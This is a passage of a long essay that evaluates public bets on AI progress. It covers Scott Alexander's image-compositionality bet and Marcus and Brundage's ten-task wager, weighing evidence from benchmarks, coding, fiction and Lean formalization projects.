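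In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how sure anyone should be after five examples. He still thought the pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough to improve compositionality. He rejected the implication in Marcus's title that Google had deceived him, because he himself had gone looking for someone to run the prompts.

Shortly afterwards, Alexander withdrew his claim to have won. He wrote in *Open Thread 245* that most of the people surveyed thought one or two prompts had passed, not three. He apologized to Vitor, added the episode to his public list of mistakes and let the bet continue.

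### From two passes to five

Many forecasters expected the bet to end soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would pass in 2023 to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen, who had carried out Surge AI's evaluation, but no model did so that year.

Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, had five raters judge ten pictures per prompt from each system. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures was correct. DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were correct, but only two of its ten farmer pictures were, mostly because the basketballs looked orange. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

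DALL-E 3 came close with the fox, so Chen showed its two best attempts to people who had not seen the prompt. They described the fox in one picture as floating near the astronaut, who wasn't holding it. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person mistook the lipstick for a cherry and another for a tongue.

The result also counts against Alexander. In *My Bet*, he guessed that DALL-E 3 would arrive in a year or two, "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and solve all these problems. It arrived on time but solved only two of them, even though OpenAI had also trained it on much better captions.

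Google's Imagen 3 did better at the end of 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, gave it four passes out of five, using at most four images per prompt. Alexander looked at Imagen 3 pictures from the same month and counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Three would still have been enough to win the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling and decided to wait for the deadline.

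On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Even if the basketball prompt had failed, the other four passes would have been enough for Alexander to win.

| Date | System | Passes out of five | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
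| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | PARTI | 2 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots for people | 3, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Chen |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. In *Open Thread 390* (2025), Alexander apologized for slightly changing the terms, claiming victory, retracting the claim and then claiming victory again, all without consulting Vitor. The change of terms could have mattered because top hats are more common on men than on robots in pictures, so using a robot probably made it easier to get the hat onto the cat. By 2024 the generators could draw people, so the robots were no longer needed.

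### Marcus's reply

Marcus responded the day after Alexander announced the result, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He agrees that Alexander won the bet and that ChatGPT-4o is "markedly better" than DALL-E 2. But he objects to the first sentence of Alexander's post, which describes the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus calls this a motte and bailey, which means proving a modest claim and then acting as if you had proved a much bolder one.

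He supported this with new failures that he found in less than an hour. One prompt asked for a row of five figures on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle. ChatGPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. When asked to check its work, the model misread the picture.

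Marcus is right about the word "master", since the terms of the bet never mention mastery and nobody could infer it from five short prompts. It would also be unfair to accuse him of changing the standard after losing, because he had objected to the size of the test in 2022, when Alexander's side appeared to have won early. But the errors he lists from the stage picture all concern the number of arms, heads or wheels. The bet was mostly about matching each item to the right subject, and the model had become much better at that.

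His other objection was contamination. The prompts had been public for three years, and a company could have paid people to make training pictures of foxes in lipstick. Alexander replied that it was trivial to show ChatGPT-4o succeeding on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had reported one such success, in which the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. It is very unlikely that anyone had trained it on that prompt. Contamination may have helped a little, but it's a poor explanation of the overall result.

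Marcus ended by offering Alexander a new bet. He predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and he attributed this to limits built into language models. The date hasn't arrived, so the prediction is *still standing*. It looks fairly safe, given how often the best generators of October 2026 failed on very hard prompts. Even if it comes true, that won't show that Marcus was right about the cause.

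### Whether the result shows more than pattern matching

Alexander wanted the bet to bear on the larger question of whether matching patterns can lead to real understanding. He thinks there is no fundamental difference between the two, whereas critics often say that AI only matches patterns and will never really understand. In his view, a system starts with shallow patterns and moves on to deeper ones, and we call the result understanding once its patterns are as deep as the ones people can match. He allows that people are still much better at a certain kind of "mental agency", but considers this a difference of degree. His evidence is the same track record of overtaken examples he cited when he made the bet.

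The best reply starts from a point Alexander raises himself. A patient person with a pencil and an eraser can follow a description of almost any length by checking one requirement at a time. Someone who knows how to combine the parts doesn't need to have seen a similar picture. If that is what understanding means, a test for it should use increasingly long and strange descriptions and measure how quickly accuracy falls, which five short prompts can't do.

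Alexander had tried one longer prompt. It asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper whose headline announced that Alexander had won. A raven on the fox's shoulder was to have a key in its mouth. ChatGPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. Alexander compared the model to a person who hears a long prompt once and has to draw it from memory. He admitted that he couldn't prove this and that the model has access to the prompt throughout. He expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue.

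Later evidence partly supports this. On the hard prompts of October 2026, a language model that drew by writing code did far better than OpenAI's image generator working alone, but still failed more than half of them. Planning the picture seems to help a lot, but not yet enough to match a careful person.

Alexander's track record is also hard to interpret, because if pattern matching can be deep enough to count as understanding, every AI success fits his view, whatever is going on inside the model. Someone who thinks ChatGPT-4o really grasps who is holding what can cite the same five pictures. Marcus makes the related point that several mechanisms can produce the same output, so a handful of outputs is little evidence of which one is at work.

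### What five prompts can establish

The final result is stronger evidence than the rules required. To win, Alexander needed a model to pass three of the five prompts, with ten tries at each. ChatGPT-4o passed all five with one try each, which answers Marcus's complaint about repeated attempts. But five prompts are too few to show that it was reliable even at this level of difficulty, because a model that failed 45% of such prompts would still get five in a row right about one time in 20.

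Fixing the prompts in advance stopped Alexander from choosing easier ones later, but it also gave developers three years to see them. It would have been better to agree on examples in 2022 and have Gwern write five new prompts of the same difficulty on the last day.

The test was small, but it was enough to settle the bet. Vitor predicted that no generator would pass by the deadline, and he lost, so the bar he set is scored as *met*. The bet was closer than the final score suggests. The best system that Chen tested in January 2024 passed only two prompts, and Vitor said afterwards that he would have won a two-year bet. Alexander's original guess of "a few months" was much further off than Vitor's prediction.

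The broader claim, that truly solving the problem would take human-level AI, is *narrowed*. AI far below human level has mostly eliminated the kind of simple failures that led Vitor to make this claim. But no generator can yet follow every description that a person could, so nobody has truly solved the problem. Vitor still thinks a true solution is very far away, and that the five prompts were a bit too easy.

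| Prediction | Verdict | Critic's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Vitor: no image generator will pass three of the five prompts by June 1, 2025 | Met | Concedes, but thinks the prompts were too easy (2025) |
| Vitor: truly solving compositionality takes human-level AI | Narrowed | Still thinks a true solution is very far away (2025) |
| Marcus: failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Still standing (date not reached) | Offered to bet on it (2025) |

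## The wager on ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of a wager on ten tasks, most of them much broader than drawing a fox in lipstick. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years there, expects AI to advance very quickly. Marcus later chose the same deadline for the new, smaller bet he offered Alexander.

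### The terms

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on how many of the ten tasks AI will be able to do by then. If it can do eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, interpreting a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries, and learning a new video game. Two more, writing legal briefs and large bug-free programs, are work for experts. The other four would challenge even the most capable people alive: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and turning published mathematical proofs into code that a computer can check.

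At these odds, the bet only makes sense for Brundage if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need roughly an 89% chance of completing each one to give him that chance. But both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the winner gains only the choice of charity. They also warned readers that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part.

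Brundage loses the bet if AI systems fail more than two of the ten tasks. The books, the screenplays and the discoveries are probably the hardest three, so he will likely need at least one of them and all seven others.

Marcus and Brundage will together choose a panel of judges to decide the result. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. They are to consider whether each task is "technically feasible" at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if nobody has tried it, for instance because there is no money in it. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task, much as a person would study screenplays before writing one, but they can't build a system for one task alone.

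### The offer to Elon Musk

Four of the tasks go back to 2022, when Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 on five predictions. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to follow a film, interpret a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *mantic monday 61422* (2022) that people arguing about AGI can never agree on a definition and have to invent a new one each time, but Marcus's list gave them specific tasks to check.

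Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other people had increased the pool fivefold within days and that the writer Kevin Kelly had offered to host the bet. Musk didn't reply. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus challenged him again. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor had offered to raise the new stake to $10 million. Musk didn't respond to this offer either.

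The bet with Brundage leaves out the kitchen task from 2022. Neither man wanted the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Dropping the task probably helped Brundage, but other changes made the bet harder for him. For example, the 2022 film task required a system to say who the characters were and what motivated them. The system must now also know when to laugh, and summarize the film without giving away the ending or making anything up.

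### Following a new film

Models are trained on a lot of text about famous films, which makes this task awkward to test. For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026), seven of the researchers watched 61 Hollywood films, none later than 1963, and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Three leading models that received only a film's title and year with each question got about 40% right, while guessing would get 25%. The researchers then removed questions until the models scored about 25% without seeing the film, which left 628 questions.

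Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 61.1% of these questions right when it had the full film with sound. It got 39.3% with 256 still frames and no sound, and 48.1% with only a transcript of the dialogue. People, who could rewatch scenes, got 82.0%, though on a sample of ten films and before the researchers removed the guessable questions.

Some of the questions, such as why a murderer doesn't leave the scene straight away, resemble Marcus's. Others are about the camera's position, which a viewer can easily miss and still follow the plot. Most of the models were also small or cheap, so 61.1% is a poor estimate of what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

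*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,327 questions about 94 films from 2023 or later, all requiring written answers. One asks how Logan's trust in Wade changes during *Deadpool & Wolverine*. To answer it, a model has to connect a promise in minute 35, an admission in minute 61 and a disappointment in minute 112. This is very close to the bet's question about how the characters' motivations change. A grading model compares each answer with a list of claims that a complete answer should contain.

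The best model that worked from the film, using frames and subtitles, made 28% of the required claims. It also contradicted 17% of the claims on the full list, a bad sign because the task forbids making things up. Even the best model with the screenplay made only 51% of the required claims, so difficulty interpreting the images can't fully explain the low scores.

But these results are hard to compare with the bet. Shaar and colleagues tested only open-weight models and reported no human score. Someone who had understood the film might well leave out half the expected points when answering from memory. A language model wrote the questions, and two people who checked a sample agreed on keeping only 83% of them.

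Summaries and humour have had less attention. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) gave nine models the subtitles of 1,012 films. The models recovered a film's premise more reliably than its full story. The full synopses were supposed to include the ending, so the study did not test whether the models could avoid spoilers. Avoiding them is probably easy, since a model that knows the ending can leave it out.

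For laughter, the nearest test is in *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (2026), which describes a program that predicted whether a comedian's audience would start laughing within the next two seconds. Given a moment just before a laugh and some other moment, it would pick the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program relied mainly on when the audience had laughed before. It isn't a language model, and its score is no evidence about whether a language model would get the jokes.

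The film task is *still standing*, because the models in these studies fell well short and the strongest systems haven't had a proper test.

### Interpreting a new novel

Novels should be easier, since many models can now take in a whole book at once. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about full-length novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. Most of the models struggled with texts of this length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Giving a model the whole book worked much better than having it search for relevant passages.

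A language model wrote the questions with the help of outside material about each novel. This made the questions harder, but the models taking the test may have been trained on some of what people had written about the books. Marcus and Brundage specified new novels and no reviews.

An older test came closer to those terms. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska and colleagues had people who had read recent novels write pairs of similar claims about them, one true and one false. A model got credit only if it judged both correctly. GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 97% for human readers. The models tested answered without much reasoning, so the gap is probably far smaller now.

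Models also need to notice when a statement about a book is false. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether they can find invented content in summaries of novels, and reports that they still do this badly. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so this too is weak evidence about the leading models.

The task about novels is rated *narrowed*. Strong models can answer many questions about long novels, but there is no good evidence yet that they can do so reliably for a newly published one.

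### Learning a new video game

The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored its own AI forecasts that August, including some about games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which the blog judged not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. The bet requires only the basics within "minutes or hours", so a model doesn't have to finish a long game that quickly. The larger problem with this evidence is that the games are decades old and players have written many guides to them.

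Results on the card game Slay the Spire were worse. In one project, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. The agents used software that seems to have been highly optimized for the game, so a general system might have done even worse. But a player who wins more than half the time on the lowest setting has arguably mastered the basics.

The best evidence for Brundage is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game and then solve new puzzles in it. The bet's game task describes nearly the same skill but requires it in "almost any new video game". A model that can solve puzzles on a grid may still be unable to steer a car in a racing game, where it has to see and react many times a second. The game task is scored *narrowed*, though it seems the most likely of the first eight to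 be met by the deadline.

### Obituaries and legal briefs

Two of the tasks mainly test whether a system makes things up. Biographies and obituaries must contain no obvious inventions, and Marcus and Brundage added after publishing the bet that these should match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. That is a high standard for something they listed as within the abilities of ordinary adults.

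No study seems to have compared AI-written obituaries with those of the Times, but researchers have measured factual errors in short AI-written biographies. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a biography into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's error rate on the same kind of prompts was roughly 3% without web search and about 1% with it.

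If an obituary makes 60 claims and the errors are independent, 55% of obituaries will be free of errors at an error rate of 1% per claim, and only 16% at 3%. The bet is more lenient, because it excludes only *obvious* inventions, and a wrong middle initial isn't obvious. The Times itself prints corrections to its obituaries. A developer with ten weeks could also have a second model check each claim against its source before publication.

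An obituary needs more than accuracy. A good obituary writer calls the family, decides what mattered in a life and finds the detail that readers will remember, none of which FActScore measures. The obituary task is *still standing* because nobody has made a qualifying attempt.

The bet requires legal briefs to be "cogent" and "persuasive" and to cite no invented cases. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. They also counted citations of real cases that didn't support the point being made, whereas the bet rules out only cases that don't exist. Invented cases are much easier to prevent, because a program can look up every citation in a database and reject any it can't find.

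A randomized trial suggests that access to real sources helps AI tools avoid hallucinations. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as those who had no AI. Students who used o1-preview, which had no access to such sources, produced more. Queen and Zou retested older findings and found that the best models have since almost stopped inventing citations in tests, although invented cases still turn up in real court filings.

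None of this shows that an AI can write a persuasive brief, because the students in the trial could correct the AI's work and their tasks were shorter than a full case. In a good test, a clerk would look up every citation, and then judges or senior lawyers would compare briefs on the same dispute without knowing who wrote them. The task is *still standing* because no one has run such a test.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

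AI systems can now write programs as long as the bet requires. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, ten times what the bet requires, and cost about $20,000, a fiftieth of the suggested budget. The agents had no internet access and used only the programming language's standard library, so they did not simply combine existing libraries. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system.

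The compiler was not free of bugs. It passed about 99% of the tests in a standard collection, and Carlini found that new features and fixes often broke something that already worked. A compiler is also an unusually convenient project for AI, because good tests already exist and the agents could compare their results with those of an established compiler. The non-expert user in Marcus's wording would not have such tests or an existing program to compare against.

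People would fail this task as well. Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* puts the industry average at about 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code, or 10 to 250 errors in a 10,000-line program. Marcus and Brundage describe the task as one for human experts, but hardly any expert could "reliably" do it if a single minor bug means failure. The judges may have to accept a program if a thorough inspection finds no bugs.

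Companies still don't trust AI's code enough to skip human review. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all of it. The coding task is scored *narrowed* because AI can write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but not reliably without bugs.

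### Books and screenplays

The most informative blind comparison of AI and professional fiction used passages no longer than 450 words. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and three leading AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors. Readers then chose between a human and an AI version.

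When the models were given only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for choosing the AI text on quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI text, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for matching the author's style. Training the model and generating the text typically cost a total of $81 per author.

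This result counts in Brundage's favor, since his bet allows some tailoring and $81 is a trivial part of the budget. The result also suggests that the flat style of ordinary chatbots comes from how companies train them rather than from a limit of the technology. But the longest of these passages is 450 words, and a 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long. A passage that short can't show whether a model can make an event on page 20 matter on page 300, as a novelist must. The model was also imitating writers who had already found a style, which is much easier than inventing one.

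The bet requires both fiction and non-fiction, and the non-fiction could be harder. Many Pulitzer-winning non-fiction books depend on years of interviews and archival work. An AI could read digitized archives and email people, but people would have to trust it enough to give it interviews, and the bet allows little or no human involvement.

AI isn't close, judging by other forms of long creative work. In August the blog Planned Obsolescence judged that a model clearly couldn't yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play that was as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an admired example of the form. It also found no convincing AI-made video of even four minutes in which two characters went through a coherent series of events, though it expected one by the end of the year.

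The Swiss director Peter Luisi's 2024 film *The Last Screenwriter* used a script that he credited to ChatGPT. This shows that a model can write a feature-length screenplay, but writing an Oscar-caliber one is much harder.

"Caliber" means that an AI doesn't have to win either prize. This helps Brundage, because the people who award them might refuse to consider a machine, but it leaves the judges with only their taste to go on. The most persuasive evidence would be a blind reading in which experienced editors or producers couldn't pick out a complete AI work from among recent finalists. Both tasks are *still standing*, with no qualifying attempt at either.

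### How many tasks AI can do

In January 2025, Marcus predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. At the end of the year, he marked the prediction as correct in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, adding "or maybe any". An independent review, *2025 in AI predictions*, also scored it as correct, but suggested that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. The prediction is *still standing* because no system had done more than four of the tasks by the deadline.

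On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He mentioned writing Pulitzer-worthy novels among the things AI still couldn't do. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra, so he couldn't have taken its ARC-AGI-3 result into account.

Whether zero is right depends on what counts as doing a task. Under a strict reading, someone must have shown that a system reliably does everything in the task's wording. Under a lenient reading, it is enough that a competent team could probably build such a system within the budget. The results for the first eight tasks under each reading are as follows.

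| Task | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | No | Unclear | Still standing (tested models fall short) |
| Interpret a new novel | No | Yes | Narrowed |
| Write biographies and obituaries | No | Yes | Still standing (no qualifying attempt) |
| Learn almost any new video game | No | Yes | Narrowed |
| Write legal briefs | No | Yes | Still standing (no qualifying attempt) |
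| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | No | Unclear | Narrowed |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No | No | Still standing (no qualifying attempt) |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No | No | Still standing (no qualifying attempt) |

The strict count is zero of the ten tasks, as Marcus says. The lenient count is four, based on judgements about what a team could do. The judgement about obituaries is the least certain, because it holds only if careful checking and editing by a model can make up for never having met the family.

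The text of the bet is much closer to the lenient reading on one point. Marcus and Brundage told the judges not to fail a task merely because no system had addressed it, so a lack of demonstrations can't justify a count of zero. That instruction is about evidence and doesn't lower the standard of the work. The novel and coding tasks both contain the word "reliably", and one invented case is enough to spoil a legal brief. So the judges should ask whether a system *could* do the task reliably at the stated cost. A sceptical judge could reasonably accept only two or three of the four today, but the wording makes zero hard to justify.

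Even four tasks would leave Brundage well short of winning. If the judges also accepted the scientific and mathematical tasks, AI would have six, and he would still need both the film and the code, or a book or screenplay that nobody has come close to producing. With a year to go, the film and the code don't seem out of reach. Capable models already exist for both, and much of what is missing is a good test for the film and more thorough checking for the code.

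*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Brundage's 2025 forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen by then. They evidently doubted the deadline or the prize-caliber tasks, rather than AI's ability to do the ordinary ones. These figures are nearly two years old and predate most of the evidence above.

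Marcus's prediction that AI will manage fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 and his 2022 prediction that it will manage fewer than three of the original five in 2029 are both *still standing*, because neither date has arrived. He remains the favourite to win the bet with Brundage, mainly because three of the ten tasks require work at the level of the world's top prizes.

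## Wagers on mathematics and scientific discovery

The last two tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet are about research. For task nine, AI must make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. For task ten, it must convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics, so Brundage's chances depend heavily on both tasks.

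### What it takes to formalize a proof

Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out the steps that a trained reader can fill in. Formalization means writing the whole argument in a language such as Lean, with nothing left out. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even, because if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, then *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, this becomes:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
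  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that if two natural numbers *m* and *n* are even, their sum is even. Lean's library, Mathlib, defines an even number as some number added to itself, so the next two lines name the halves of *m* and *n* as *a* and *b*. The last line gives *a* + *b* as half of *m* + *n*, and a small program called omega does the arithmetic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

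Lean can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The faulty version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

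This mistake would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the faulty version. Accidentally making a statement too easy is worse, because a model could then prove it and Lean would accept the proof.

### The 20-paper test

Marcus and Brundage later softened task ten after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who first framed the challenge. In the clarified version, an AI succeeds if it formalizes 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may quote only theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that someone can trace back to those libraries by reading at most *N* more pages. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced.

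The restriction makes the task much easier. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. A typical new paper may rest on decades of results missing from the library, and under the original wording the AI might have had to formalize those too.

Getting all 20 right is still demanding. If an AI has a probability *p* of succeeding on each paper, and the papers are independent, it passes with probability *p*²⁰. At 95% per paper, its chance of passing is only 36%, and it needs about 96.6% per paper for an even chance. But the suggested budget of $1 million is $50,000 per paper, and the AI can keep trying until Lean accepts a proof. Mistakes in the statements are the errors most likely to survive, so the judges would need an expert in each area to check what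 the AI had proved.

Marcus's 2022 version of the prediction, for 2029, had no such restriction. A prediction market on it, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, uses a more lenient standard, which requires an AI to handle at least three quarters of the proofs in that year's new mathematics preprints. Traders put the chance of an AI meeting it at 83%.

### The formalizations of 2026

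The most famous formalization of the year was of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this completed a well-known list of 100 formalization challenges that had been open for 20 years. Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the proof and had to formalize large pieces of number theory to do so. In that respect the job was much harder than the 20-paper test, which lets the AI start from results already in a library.

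The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is bigger still. The human proof that the list of these groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reported that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had formalized the proof in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

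People cannot easily confirm exactly what Axiom's agents proved, because the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to Xena's post, no one had yet claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

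OpenAI's October release shows that a paper's Lean code can differ greatly from the paper itself. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. An AI that formalized the right theorem 87% of the time, as these numbers would suggest, would have about a 6% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. This is a poor estimate of what the AI could do, though, because OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem and seems to have released some of it unfinished.

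OpenAI's newest result needs the same care. In papers dated December 4, the company disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must have the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. In the papers, OpenAI also says there are infinitely many counterexamples.

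The work most like the 20-paper test is a less famous effort by Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who says he was probably the worst student in a 2025 course on Lean. He began formalizing research papers with language models in February 2026. Within a month, he and a collaborator had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean, and more than a dozen mathematicians in their field have since done the same. Taylor reports that the early code was extremely poor but improved dramatically over the next nine months. About ten hours of classes had taught him enough to check that the models had formalized his results correctly.

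These were ordinary research papers, the kind the bet covers. But the authors chose which papers to try, and they knew what the theorems were supposed to mean. In what Taylor calls semi-autoformalization, a person also guides the definitions and statements, where an undetected mistake would do the most damage.

Some experts think much of this code is worthless for other purposes. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on sphere packing whose members found it easier to discard AI-written code than to clean it up. The seven specialists who wrote the paper also expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value. This is a serious problem for mathematics, but it doesn't affect the bet, which only requires code that a computer can check.

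None of these projects was the 20-paper test, which nobody appears to have run. Companies choose which theorems to formalize and announce the ones that work, whereas the test requires success on every paper, across different areas. Still, an AI that can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days should handle most papers whose prerequisites are already in Mathlib. A competent team with the bet's budget would probably pass, so under the lenient reading of the bet, AI can already do this task. Task ten is scored *narrowed* because the systems can handle very hard proofs, but nobody has shown that they can handle *arbitrary* ones.

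### Three candidates for a Nobel-caliber discovery

Task nine is harder to judge because the strongest candidates are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. A strict judge could accept only discoveries in physics, chemistry or medicine, which would rule out all the results below. But Marcus and Brundage wrote "Nobel-caliber", which seems to refer to a discovery's importance. On that reading, the judges have to decide how much the result matters and how much people contributed to it.

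The Riemann hypothesis is about the function that equals

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis puts every zero of the function on the line where the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers occur. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out. Its importance is not in doubt.

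*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked all 17 million lines of Levent Alpöge's code within a day. They compared the theorem in the code with the statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

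The work does not meet task nine because Alpöge took part in it. In the letter announcing the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, he explains that he had planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right situation to try this. The proof builds on an older one by Stepanov, which solved an analogous problem using multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude looked at imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge found this astonishing, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

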